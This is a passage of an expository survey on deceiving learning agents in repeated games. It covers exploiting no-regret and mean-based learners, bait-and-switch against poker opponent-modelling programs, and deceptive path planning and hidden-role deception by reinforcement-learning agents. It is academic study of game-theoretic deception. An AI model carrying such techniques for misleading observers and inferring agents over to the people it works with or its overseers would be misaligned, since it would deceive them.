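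### Learners that randomise

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof that no deterministic learner can avoid this kind of prediction. An opponent who can run the learner's algorithm can predict each choice, and makes the chosen action score 0 and every other action score 1. The learner scores nothing for the whole match. At least one of its actions was chosen in no more than half the rounds, so playing that action every round would have scored at least half a point per round on average.

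That shortfall is the learner's regret, measured here against the best single action in hindsight. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer, whatever the opponent does. The standard example, multiplicative weights, uses the same scores as fictitious play but turns them into probabilities. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an action whose score is one point higher than another's is 1 + ε times as likely to be played, for some small ε. If ε suits the length of the match, the average regret is at most 2√(ln *n* / *T*), where *n* is the number of the learner's actions and *T* is the number of rounds. For three actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.07 points a round.

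In a zero-sum game, the deceiver's total payoff over *T* rounds can exceed *T* times the minimax value by at most the learner's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) examines how much a deceiver can gain within that limit against multiplicative weights and related algorithms. A deceiver that only plays its equilibrium strategy gains while the learner is still finding out which of its own actions are bad, and a slow learning rate prolongs this period. In rock-paper-scissors, no action is bad against an even mix, so the deceiver has to alternate between strategies, and a fast learning rate then helps the deceiver. The learner does best with a rate proportional to 1/√*T*, which limits the deceiver's total gain above the minimax value to the order of √*T*. Against fictitious play, this gain can grow in proportion to *T*.

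### Exploiting a learner that has no regret

Outside zero-sum games, having no regret is not enough to protect a learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves this with the game below, where 0.1 replaces a payoff that, in the paper, shrinks as the match gets longer.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
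| Deceiver plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Deceiver plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The deceiver would like to play Bottom against Right. If it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner switches to Middle and the deceiver loses 2. If it announces Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff against Right is at most zero, so the Stackelberg value is zero.

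Suppose the deceiver plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. During the first half the learner settles on Left, and the deceiver earns nothing. By halfway the learner's scores are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Each round of Bottom then lowers Left's score by a point and raises Middle's by a point. Left falls behind Right after about 50 rounds, and Middle catches up with Right only at the end of the match. Right therefore has the best record for the remaining 450 or so rounds, and the deceiver earns 2 points in each, about 900 in all.

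Those figures are for a learner that always plays the action with the highest score. Multiplicative weights shifts its probabilities gradually and would lose less in a match this short. But it is a mean-based learner, meaning it hardly ever plays an action whose past total is clearly below the highest. Deng and colleagues prove that against any such learner, the deceiver's average in their game approaches one point a round as the match gets longer.

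The learner's total is close to zero, and no single action would have earned it more than zero over the whole match, so it did nothing wrong by the usual measure. Its mistake is visible only in the rounds where it played Right. The deceiver played Bottom in all of those rounds, and Middle would have earned the learner about 450 points.

### Holding the deceiver to the Stackelberg value

Swap regret measures this mistake. It is the most that a learner could have gained by a consistent substitution, such as playing Middle every time it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, no deceiver can average more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. This is because low swap regret means that, across the rounds in which the learner took a given action, that action was close to a best response to the deceiver's average play. The deceiver could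 therefore have announced that average as a fixed strategy and done about as well, so it can't average much more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds. Any no-regret algorithm gives this protection to a learner with only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret.

Low swap regret is also necessary to hold a deceiver to the Stackelberg value. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, show that whenever a learning algorithm can suffer a swap regret of *R*, some game lets a deceiver earn *R*/2 more than that value. A learner that reacts faster to change still needs low swap regret. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, describe a game in which each player has three actions and the learner uses gradient ascent, which gives it low regret over every stretch of the match.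 A deceiver that switches whenever the learner has committed fully to one action averages 1/2, while the Stackelberg value is 1/3.

A modeller can have this protection and still predict its opponent. If its forecasts are calibrated, then over all the rounds in which it gave an action a 70% chance, the opponent took that action about 70% of the time. Fikioris and colleagues recall an older result that best responding to calibrated forecasts guarantees low swap regret. Against an honest opponent, this approach has only a modest disadvantage. The learner still finds the best response to a fixed mixed strategy, though the standard bound on its regret is √*n* times that of multiplicative weights. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) adds that no algorithm does better than such a learner in the long run against every possible opponent, whereas some algorithms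 do improve on certain classic no-regret algorithms in this sense.

The protection can take many rounds to work. In an example from Hartline, the leader has a Stackelberg value of zero and gets a point only if the follower picks Left, which gives the follower a small amount ε less than Right. If ε is 0.01, a follower with an average swap regret of just 0.005 can still pick Left half the time, which gives the leader half a point a round. Mistakes that barely hurt the follower can therefore help the leader a lot, and the follower has little reason to correct them quickly.

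The guarantee also depends on the setting. Mansour and colleagues find that when the learner has private information, as in a card game, keeping swap regret low separately for each piece of information does not protect it, and they propose a stronger condition that does. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show that a deceiver may be able to manipulate a group of learners even though every member has low swap regret. Their remedy has the learners compute a Nash equilibrium every round, and they give evidence that no alternative needs much less computation. A learner whose budget must last the whole match cannot guarantee low regret against every opponent, but Fikioris and colleagues construct one that still limits the deceiver to a version of the Stackelberg value adapted to budgets.

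Deceiving these better learners optimally can also be computationally hard. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove that finding a near-optimal sequence against multiplicative weights is NP-hard, even when the learner changes its play very slowly, and that the deceiver's shortfall from the optimum can grow in proportion to *T*. As with fictitious play, this limits the search for the best deception in arbitrary games, but in Deng and colleagues' game the deceiver only needs to switch once, halfway through.

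### Learners with a short memory

Many learning rules depend only on both players' moves in the last few rounds and the order of those moves. Chakraborty and Stone (2008), in *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries*, point out that such an opponent turns the repeated game into a single-player planning problem. If the opponent's choice depends on the last *k* rounds, those rounds are the state, and after each move by the player the newest round replaces the oldest. With two actions a side and *k* = 3, there are only 64 states. The player can then use standard planning methods to find the policy that earns the most reward, which will include bait wherever the later gain outweighs the initial loss.

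The player first has to learn how the opponent responds in each state. Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm assumes that in any state it has not yet seen, the opponent will make the move that is best for the player. It therefore seeks out unfamiliar states until it has either tried them or found that they are not worth reaching. It recomputes its policy whenever it learns something new about the opponent.

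The algorithm was tested in a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. One opponent cooperated as long as the player had cooperated at least once in the last three rounds. Within about ten rounds, the algorithm learned to defect twice, cooperate once and repeat, for an average of 3.67 per round. A stricter opponent punished any defection in the last three rounds. The algorithm took about 55 rounds to settle on permanent cooperation, which earns 3 per round and is the best possible result against this opponent. The algorithm also played Chicken, where each player prefers a different equilibrium, against two gradient learners designed to converge to an equilibrium. In every run, it steered the learner to the equilibrium that paid the algorithm 4 and the learner 2.

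The lenient opponent in the first test follows a rule and predicts nothing, so the algorithm exploits it without giving it a false belief. Chakraborty and Stone also tested the algorithm against a limited-memory version of fictitious play, which does predict. Across six games with competing equilibria, the algorithm reached its highest possible payoff against this opponent every time.

Exploration can do permanent damage, however. Suppose the opponent in the prisoner's dilemma either always cooperates or cooperates until the player first defects and then defects forever. The two behave identically until the player defects. Defecting is the best policy against the first, but a single defection ends cooperation permanently with the second, so no player can be sure of playing optimally against both. Chakraborty and Stone avoid this problem only where the player meets a series of opponents from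 the same population, such as bidders in successive auctions. Each new opponent starts with no record of the player's actions, so the player can apply what it learned from the previous opponent, even if learning it lowered its payoff in that encounter.

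## Bluffing against poker programs that model their opponents

A poker player sees every bet but sees the opponent's cards only if neither player folds, whereas a learner in rock-paper-scissors sees every move its opponent makes. A program that models its poker opponent therefore has to make assumptions about the cards it didn't see, and a deceiver can exploit those assumptions.

### Vexbot and the folding trap

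Much of this work concerns Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up over four rounds of betting. In the limit version every bet has a fixed size, which doubles for the last two rounds. Even with two players, the limit game has about 10¹⁸ states, so programs have to simplify it.

*Game-Tree Search with Adaptation in Stochastic Imperfect-Information Games* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2006) describes Vexbot, a program that searches through all the ways a hand could continue. Where the opponent has to act, Vexbot uses how often this opponent has folded, called and raised after the same sequence of bets. At a showdown, it uses a histogram of the hands the opponent has shown after that sequence. In its simplest form, it then takes the action with the highest expected value.

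In one example, the program has bet on the last round and the opponent has raised. Folding would lose the four small bets the program has put in (a small bet is the stake in the first two rounds). Calling would raise its total contribution to six and the pot to twelve. In the histogram, a fifth of such raises are bluffs. Calling with a middling hand that beats only the bluffs is then worth 0.2 × 12 − 6 = −3.6 small bets, slightly better than the −4 from folding. If less than a sixth of the raises were bluffs, folding would be better, and the program would fold every middling hand.

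A deceiver therefore needs only a small change in the histogram. Vexbot favours recent hands by multiplying its older data by a factor such as 0.95 whenever it adds an observation. With that factor, four strong hands in a row, shown after the same raise, would lower the estimated share of bluffs from 20% to 16%. The real number would differ because Vexbot also pools data across the histograms of similar betting sequences. Some of these groupings count the raises in a hand regardless of the round, so an opponent could build a reputation with small bets in early rounds and exploit it with large bets in later ones.

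Billings (2006), in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, calls one consequence a "folding trap". If Vexbot's data suggest that the opponent bluffs slightly too rarely, it may fold all its marginal hands and then miss the showdowns that could correct the mistake. Against an opponent who keeps changing style, Vexbot can swing from one extreme to the other. Billings, one of the program's designers, thought that a master player could stay a step ahead and beat it easily, though he did not base this on a controlled test.

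The published matches do not settle whether a false image can deceive a program that models its opponents. Vexbot beat six other programs over at least 40,000 hands each, but as Billings and colleagues describe them, none of the six tried to build a false image. Vexbot lost to a human expert by 0.022 small bets a hand over 3,739 hands, a margin that luck could easily produce.

Billings still preferred adaptation to a fixed strategy. A human can probe a fixed program for weaknesses without fear of punishment, then exploit them indefinitely. One way to counter this is to give the fixed program fewer weaknesses. In *Potential-aware automated abstraction of sequential games* (2007), Gilpin, Sandholm and Sørensen reported that their program GS3 beat Vexbot by a statistically significant margin. GS3 does not model its opponent, and it approximates equilibrium play more closely than earlier programs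 did.

### What a folded hand conceals

Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, a paper first presented in 2005, work out how a Bayesian modeller should treat hands that end in a fold. For each strategy that the opponent might be using, the modeller needs the probability of what it saw. After a showdown it knows the opponent's cards, so it multiplies together the probabilities of the opponent's actions with those cards. After a fold, it has to add up that product over all the cards the opponent could have held:

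P(observed hand | strategy) ∝ the sum over possible cards *D* of [the product of the probabilities of the opponent's actions with *D*].

This sum can make a bluffer indistinguishable from a player who never bluffs. Suppose a modeller in Kuhn poker holds the queen and folds to an opening bet. The bettor had either the king or the jack, so the hand supports each strategy in proportion to P(bet with king) + P(bet with jack). This is 1 + 0 for a player who bets every king and no jacks, and 0 + 1 for a player who bets every jack and no kings. The folded hand therefore gives the modeller no reason to prefer either strategy.

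Southey and colleagues consider three ways to act on these probabilities. The modeller can choose the best response to the whole distribution of strategies, which they call Bayesian best response. It can respond only to the most probable strategy, but then it may never test the alternatives. Or it can draw a strategy at random, according to the probabilities, and respond to that one. Random draws will sometimes make the modeller call where it would otherwise have folded, so it can escape a folding trap.

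All three responses use a model in which the opponent's strategy never changes. Southey and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic. They postponed work on opponents that learn, and on how to deceive them, until they could model fixed opponents reliably.

### A false image in Kuhn poker

In this example the deceiver plays first. One of the first player's equilibrium strategies, with *a* = 1/3, is to bet every king, bluff with a third of the jacks, and pass every queen, then call a bet with the queen two times in three. To bait the modeller, the deceiver plays this strategy without the bluffs. Once the modeller has learned to fold every queen to a bet, while otherwise keeping to its equilibrium strategy, the deceiver reverses its opening play, betting every jack and passing every king.

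The table gives the deceiver's average result for each of the six equally likely deals, with the deceiver's card first.

| Deal | Bait, modeller still at equilibrium | Bait, modeller folds queens | After the switch, modeller folds queens |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, queen | 4/3 | 1 | 1 |
| King, jack | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Queen, king | −5/3 | −5/3 | −5/3 |
| Queen, jack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jack, king | −1 | −1 | −2 |
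| Jack, queen | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average per hand | −1/18 | −1/9 | 1/9 |
| Compared with equilibrium | 0 | −1/18 | +1/6 |

Like feigned timidity, the bait costs nothing while the modeller still plays its equilibrium strategy.

The modeller then learns that the deceiver bets only with kings. Calling with a queen would lose two chips and folding loses one, so the modeller folds every queen. It used to call with a third of them, and the deceiver no longer wins the extra chip from those calls. The deceiver's average result falls from −1/18 to −1/9 chips per hand, so from this point it loses an extra 1/18 of a chip per hand by baiting the modeller.

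After the switch, betting with the jack makes the opponent fold the queen, so the deceiver wins a chip instead of losing one. The bet loses an extra chip against the king, but this loss is smaller than the gain against the queen. The deceiver also benefits from passing with the king. A bet would make the opponent fold either the queen or the jack, whereas a pass still wins a chip from the queen and may lead the opponent to bluff with the jack and lose two. The deceiver now wins 1/9 of a chip per hand, which is 1/6 of a chip more than at equilibrium.

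Suppose the deceiver continues the bait for *N* hands after the modeller has adjusted, and the modeller then takes *M* hands to stop folding its queens. The deceiver's expected profit, compared with equilibrium play, is

*M*/6 − *N*/18.

The deceiver gains chips overall if *M* is more than a third of *N*. For example, after 60 hands of costly bait, the deceiver breaks even if the modeller relearns in 20 hands and gains 10 chips if relearning takes 80.

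The deceiver also has to work out when the modeller has adjusted, because it cannot see the queens the modeller folds. At equilibrium, the modeller calls one king bet in six. A run of 17 king bets without a call therefore has less than a 5% chance at equilibrium, and takes about 51 hands. If the modeller was folding its queens throughout, waiting for such a run costs the deceiver 2.8 chips, which it recovers within 17 hands of switching.

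### How quickly the modeller can relearn

The modeller's own card determines how much it learns from the deceiver's opening bets.

| Modeller's card | How often the deceiver bets during the bait | How often the deceiver bets after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Half the time | Never |
| Queen | Half the time | Half the time |
| King | Never | Half the time |
| All hands | A third of the time | A third of the time |

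The false image harms the modeller when it folds a queen, and those hands look the same before and after the switch. The modeller can detect the switch when it holds other cards. With the king, it knows that any bettor must hold a lower card, and when it calls, it sees the jack. A program that records bets separately for each card it holds can therefore detect the change quickly, but it still has to decide how much weight to give the older evidence.

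Suppose a modeller somehow learns every card after every hand and gives all hands equal weight. Calling with the queen becomes worthwhile when more than a quarter of the bets on record come from jacks, which happens once the hands since the switch exceed a third of the bait hands. If the deceiver played *F* free bait hands before the modeller adjusted and *N* costly ones afterwards, it gains (*F* + *N*)/3 × 1/6 = (*F* + *N*)/18 after the switch. Subtracting the *N*/18 that the bait cost leaves a profit of *F*/18. The whole profit therefore comes from the modeller's initial delay, and extra bait after it has adjusted adds nothing.

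Forgetting old hands limits how long the later phase can last. With Vexbot's example factor of 0.95, the modeller would call again after observing six bets from jacks, however long the bait had lasted. If the modeller saw every card, that would take about 18 hands and earn the deceiver 3 chips. But a modeller that folds its queens sees a jack only when the deceiver bets it against a king, which happens one hand in six. If the modeller learned only from those showdowns, it would need about 36 hands, and the deceiver would earn 6 chips.

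Forgetting also makes the estimate less accurate against an honest opponent. If a quarter of an unchanging opponent's bets came from jacks, an estimate with this factor would typically be off by about seven percentage points. The modeller would keep switching between calling and folding even though the opponent's play had not changed.

The program that Hoehn and colleagues tested in Kuhn poker explores for a set number of hands, estimates the opponent's strategy, and then plays a best response for the rest of the match without relearning. Exploring for 50 hands worked well against a range of opponents with fixed strategies. But a second player who knew this schedule could imitate the timid player described earlier for those 50 hands, which would cost about 3 chips in total against the program's exploratory strategy. Bluffing every jack and calling with every queen for the remaining 150 hands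 of a 200-hand match would then win about 67 chips more than equilibrium play would.

Hoehn and colleagues also tried Exp3, a bandit algorithm with guarantees that hold against deceptive opponents, but it usually did worse than the other methods against opponents with fixed strategies.

### Reading the bets without the cards

Ganzfried and Sandholm avoid the problem of hidden cards by building their model from public actions alone. Their program, Deviation-Based Best Response (DBBR), compares the opponent's betting frequencies with those of a precomputed approximate equilibrium. If the opponent raises 30% of the time where the equilibrium strategy raises 50%, DBBR's main version models the opponent as raising with its best 30% of hands.

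This assumption would help the deceiver in the Kuhn example. The equilibrium strategy with *a* = 1/3 bets 4/9 of the time, and the bait bets 3/9. The model removes the weakest bets to match the lower frequency, which leaves only the kings. After the switch the deceiver still bets 3/9 of the time, so the estimate of its opening bets stays the same. The deceiver calls more often after passing, but the model assigns those calls to queens and jacks because it has already assigned every king to the opening bets. If the modeller responded only by giving up its own bluffs, the deceiver would still gain 1/9 per hand over equilibrium.

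In the published matches, DBBR also played an equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands while it gathered data. In the Kuhn example, a wait that long would let the deceiver play 1,000 hands of bait at no loss. That bait would be worth about 56 chips, even against a modeller that saw every card and weighted all hands equally.

In limit hold'em, the method won more from weak opponents than a fixed equilibrium program did. It won 1.156 small bets a hand from Dr. Sahbak, an entrant in a 2008 computer poker competition, while the equilibrium program won 0.665. Against a program that always raised, the method won 1.391 and the equilibrium program won 0.791.

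DBBR showed another weakness against the program that always raised. On the 1,006th hand, DBBR kept raising on the last round with a very weak hand. It had almost no record of how this opponent responded to such raises, so it based its estimate on the equilibrium strategy, which would have folded weak hands there. The opponent raised again, as it always did. DBBR's win rate in this match fell for several hundred hands before it recovered. This opponent wasn't trying to deceive DBBR, but a deceptive one could cause the same error by playing conventionally in common situations and unusually in rare ones.

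### Models that miss even a fixed opponent

A program's model of its opponent can stay wrong indefinitely, even if the opponent never changes strategy. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls a method consistent if its model always approaches a fixed opponent's true strategy as the number of games grows. Ganzfried proves that the practical form of Bayesian best response, which samples a small number of strategies before the match and updates only their probabilities, is not consistent.

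The proof uses rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the opponent mixes evenly, and the modeller's three sampled strategies give rock, paper and scissors the following probabilities:

- 0.2, 0.4, 0.4
- 0.6, 0.3, 0.1
- 0.2, 0.3, 0.5

Bayes' rule converges on one of the three sampled strategies, even though an equal blend of them would match the opponent exactly. Over a long match the opponent plays each move about equally often, so the support for each strategy depends on the product of the probabilities it gives the three moves. The products are 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030. The first strategy's small advantage over the third compounds as the match continues, and its probability approaches 1.

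The best response to that strategy is always to throw scissors, for an expected gain of 0.2 points a round. Against the even mixer, the expected gain is zero. An opponent who realised this could start throwing rock and win every round until the modeller adjusted. The opponent would have set this bait without sacrificing anything or playing unusually.

The result applies to a fixed sample, not to exact Bayesian updating, which requires too much computation in large games. Ganzfried's proposed method searches all possible strategies for the most probable one by solving an optimisation problem that a computer can handle efficiently. In Kuhn poker, against 100 randomly generated fixed opponents, it averaged 0.573 chips a hand after 3,000 hands. Bayesian best response with ten samples averaged 0.557, and a perfect response would have earned 0.576. The lack of consistency therefore reduced winnings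 only slightly in this small game, although ten samples would cover a much smaller share of the possible strategies in a large game.

Even the new method is consistent only if the modeller keeps playing strategies that reveal enough about the opponent. Ganzfried notes that best responding to the current model does not guarantee this, which is a more general form of the folding trap. Consistency against fixed opponents also does not protect against a deceiver. The new method weights old and new hands equally, so a long run of hands played as bait would keep influencing the model long after the deceiver had switched strategies.

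### Programs that learn how to adapt

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) train a neural network to model its opponents. A transformer condenses the record of previous hands against the same opponent, including any cards shown, into a summary that influences the program's next action. They train the whole network by reinforcement learning against strong earlier versions of the program, a wider pool of its past versions, and a set of hand-made weak players.

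The researchers tested the program in Kuhn poker and in Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two betting rounds. Its opponents were the weak players from training and others it had never played. The table gives average winnings per hand in big blinds, the standard unit of stakes. The last row is the average of the published maximum for each opponent.

| | Kuhn, familiar opponents | Kuhn, new opponents | Leduc, familiar opponents | Leduc, new opponents |
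|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without the record | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Perfect response | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 1.92 |

In Leduc hold'em, hiding the record of earlier hands cuts the program's winnings by about half, and that record is the part of the input that a deceiver could shape. In Kuhn poker, the program earns over 90% of the possible winnings from familiar opponents but only about half from new ones, so some of its skill seems to depend on recognising styles from training. It nearly breaks even against an equilibrium opponent in Leduc hold'em, which suggests that learning to exploit weak players did not badly damage its ordinary play.

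The hand-made opponents include a player who always folds, a "maniac" who bets or raises at nearly every chance, and a "nit" who plays only strong cards. All but one follow fixed probabilities. The exception, in Kuhn poker, switches between the maniac and the folder every 50 hands. This tests whether the program can follow a change of style, but the opponent does not time its switches to exploit what the program has learned. The past versions the program met in training could adapt to it and may have given it some practice against changing play, but Murgoci and colleagues did not measure how well it copes with a deceiver.

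Few controlled experiments have tested deception against poker programs that model their opponents. Hoehn et al. and Ganzfried also used fixed opponents, so their results show how much such a program can win by exploiting real weaknesses, but not how much it could lose to an opponent that fakes them.

Murgoci and colleagues cite the 2026 GTO Wizard Benchmark as evidence that language models struggle to match specialised poker programs, especially against equilibrium play. Equilibrium opponents do not adapt, so such matches measure general playing strength. To test whether a language model can be baited, an opponent would have to show it a consistent habit and then break that habit.

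## Deceptive policies against an observer that infers goals

A modeller can also try to infer what its opponent wants. Someone planning to ambush a cash van, for example, might watch its route to guess which bank it is heading for. Research on this problem calls the modeller an observer. The observer treats each possible goal as a type, and movement towards a goal as evidence for it. The deceiver tries to reach its real goal while the observer expects it to go somewhere else. It may have only one journey, so it often has to mislead the observer and benefit from the deception on the same path.

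### Making the observer's belief part of the state

Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, treat this as a planning problem. In ordinary planning, the reward depends on the agent's position *s* and its action *a*. In theirs it also depends on the observer's current belief *B*, because an observer that has guessed correctly can set a trap at the goal. The deceiver looks for the policy π that achieves

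max over π of E[Σₜ *L*(*s*ₜ, *B*ₜ, *a*ₜ)],

where *L* is the belief-dependent reward and the sum runs over all the steps of the journey. Each action moves the agent and may also change the observer's belief, according to a rule that the deceiver knows. If the next belief depends only on the current position, belief and action, the deceiver can treat each pair of position and belief as a single state and plan as it would against a learner with a short memory.

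A corridor of three squares can illustrate such a plan. The real goal is at one end, a false goal is at the other, and the observer always believes that one of them is the agent's goal. After each step, the observer keeps its belief with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1, it adopts whichever goal the agent has just approached or is standing on. The agent earns 10 points for each step it spends on the real goal while the observer believes in the false one, loses 10 for each step there while the observer is right, and earns nothing elsewhere. The best policy is as follows.

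| Agent's position | Observer believes in the false goal | Observer believes in the real goal |
|---|---|---|
| Real goal | Stay | Move to the middle |
| Middle | Move to the real goal | Move to the false goal |
| False goal | Move to the middle | Stay |

This policy produces a cycle that lasts 22 steps on average. The agent spends nine of them on the real goal undetected, one more there after the observer has identified it, and twelve away from it. It earns 80 points per cycle, or about 3.6 a step. An honest agent that walks to its goal and stays there will eventually lose 10 points on every step.

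Ornik and Topcu used the same payoffs and belief rule on a larger grid with three goals. Their optimal policy followed the same cycle and averaged about 3.9 points a step. They also tested closing parts of the grid to the agent. Closing one false goal made almost no difference to its reward, because it could still feign interest in the other, but closing both cut the reward substantially. In the corridor, closing the false goal would reduce the best long-run average to zero.

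The observer in these examples has no memory, so the same trick works every time. It also never moves, and affects the agent only through the reward. *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) lets the observer act. In its main example, a robot has to visit two regions, A and C, and must not enter a third, B, before visiting C. The observer wrongly assumes that the robot is heading for only one region, infers which one from the robot's latest moves, and places a trap accordingly. The robot's planning state therefore includes its progress through the task and the observer's current guess.

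The robot completed its task 97% of the time against this observer, but only 34% of the time when the observer knew the whole task and both sides played their equilibrium strategies. The difference reflects both the robot's deception and the observer's wrong idea of the task, which would lead it to place some traps badly even if the robot did not try to mislead it. Li and colleagues did not test a robot that ignored the observer's beliefs, so their results do not separate the two effects.

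### Hiding a goal and faking one

A deceiver can hide its goal by making moves that fit several goals equally well, or it can act as if it were pursuing a different goal. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first dissimulation and the second simulation. Simulation usually sets the agent back more at first, because the agent has to make moves that are bad for its real goal, but its effect can be stronger and last longer. The agent in the corridor simulates, since it stands on the false goal until the observer is convinced.

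Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, developed a method for dissimulation called the ambiguity model. It estimates how an observer would judge each goal by asking how efficient the path so far would be if that goal were the real one. The calculation uses Q-values: *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward an agent pursuing goal *i* can expect after taking action *a* in position *s*. The path's shortfall for goal *i* is

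Δᵢ = the sum over all steps so far of [*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − the highest *Q*ᵢ available in *s*].

This is zero for a perfectly efficient path and negative for any other. If the observer starts with equal probabilities for all goals, its estimated probability for goal *i* is exp(Δᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Δⱼ) over all goals. The agent first discards actions that make too little progress towards its real goal. It then takes the remaining action that gives these probabilities the highest entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is greatest when all goals look equally likely.

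Suppose there are two goals, one real and one false. A path that is perfectly efficient for the real goal and one point short for the false goal gives the real goal a probability of 73%, with an entropy of 0.84 bits. A path that is one point short for both gives it 50%, with the maximum entropy of 1 bit. A third path, two points short for the real goal and perfect for the false one, gives it 12%. But the entropy of this path is only 0.53 bits, so the ambiguity model would reject it even though it misleads the observer the most.

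Liu and colleagues also tested their policies on people, who identified the real reward function less reliably than they did with an honest agent. Ambiguity can therefore work on observers who do not use the formula.

### Learning to be ambiguous

The ambiguity model needs accurate Q-values for every goal, which an agent can calculate exactly if it has a complete map. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the method breaks down when the agent has to learn the Q-values by trial and error. The original approach trains a separate honest agent for each goal. These agents learn a lot about the direct routes but little about the ground between them, where an ambiguous path usually runs.

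Lewis and Miller's alternative, the deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM), trains the agents for all the goals together. At each step, every agent proposes an action, and the system usually takes the most ambiguous of those that make enough progress. Early in training it chooses more randomly, because the Q-values are still unreliable. All the agents learn from each action's result, so training covers the places the final deceptive path will visit. DEAM's paths to its goal were about 1.1 times as long as the shortest path, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model trained by trial and error. Against an observer that only watched, DEAM was about as deceptive as the version with exact Q-values.

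In a harder test, a pirate tried to reach the agent's goal first. The pirate estimated the probability of each goal, headed for the most likely one, and moved at the same speed as the agent. The discrete version used 40 combinations of map and goals, with ten random starting positions for each.

| Agent | Capture rate |
|---|---|
| DEAM | 54.0% |
| Ambiguity model with exact Q-values | 57.1% |
| Honest agent | 64.5% |
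| Ambiguity model trained by trial and error | 79.5% |

Chance could easily explain the small difference between the first two. The trial-and-error version did worse than honesty because it often made moves that neither misled the pirate nor brought the agent closer to its goal, which gave the pirate time to overtake it.

DEAM's advantage over honesty was smaller than Lewis and Miller had expected, because some of its deceptive moves backfired. Some lowered the pirate's estimate for the real goal but left it the most likely one. If the estimate falls from 90% to 60%, for example, the pirate keeps going the same way and the agent has wasted a step. Other moves convinced the pirate to head for a false goal, but that goal lay on the pirate's way to the real one. Both problems arise because the ambiguity model rewards uncertainty whether or not it helps the agent. A planner using Ornik and Topcu's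 method would avoid them if its state also included the pirate's position, since a false belief would then count only if it led to a better result.

### Misleading teammates about a hidden role

In social deduction games such as Werewolf, players try to work out who is secretly on the other side. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) introduces one such game, Rescue the General. In its main scenario, four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two soldiers. One red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and one green soldier collects wood. Only the red soldier can see which team the others are on.

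Aitchison and colleagues gave the red soldier a bonus for misleading the rest. It depends on how much an action would change another player's belief if that player used Bayes' rule:

ρ = (probability that red would take this action) / (average probability of this action over all roles, weighted by the other player's current beliefs).

The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive when the action makes the player look less red. Suppose a blue soldier thinks there is a 20% chance that a stranger is red. Red soldiers would take a certain action half the time, and other soldiers would take it a tenth of the time. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, so ρ is about 2.8 and the bonus is −1.0. If red soldiers would chop wood a tenth of the time and others three tenths, chopping wood earns about +1.0. The bonus is close to zero when the other player is already certain whether the player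 is red.

To calculate the bonus, the red soldier needs to know how each role tends to behave and what the other player thinks it has seen. Aitchison and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate this, using the other agents' actual predictions as the correct answers. A deceiver facing unfamiliar players would not have those predictions, and if its estimates were wrong, the bonus could reward actions that fooled nobody.

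Blue soldiers trained against the rewarded deceivers assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles, compared with 0.707 for those trained against red soldiers without the bonus. Knowing only how many soldiers each team had would have given 0.659. But each average comes from four training runs, and with margins of error of 0.08 and 0.07, the two ranges overlap.

The deception did little to help red win. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 means that blue rescued the general. Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive, so deception may have been hard to learn or not worth much in this game. The green soldier became more deceptive without any reward for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to imitate green, so green had to look like something else to avoid being shot by blue.

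### Feigning preferences to a leader

An observer can also infer preferences from choices. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first. A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs can learn them by trying different strategies and watching the responses. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) considers followers who exploit this by consistently acting like a different type. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to followers who can feign any payoffs.

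The game below is based on one of their examples, with the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0.1 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 0.1 |

The leader wants the follower to play Left, and an honest follower does if the leader plays Top at most 90% of the time. The leader therefore commits to playing Top exactly 90% of the time. It earns 0.9 per round and the follower earns 0.1.

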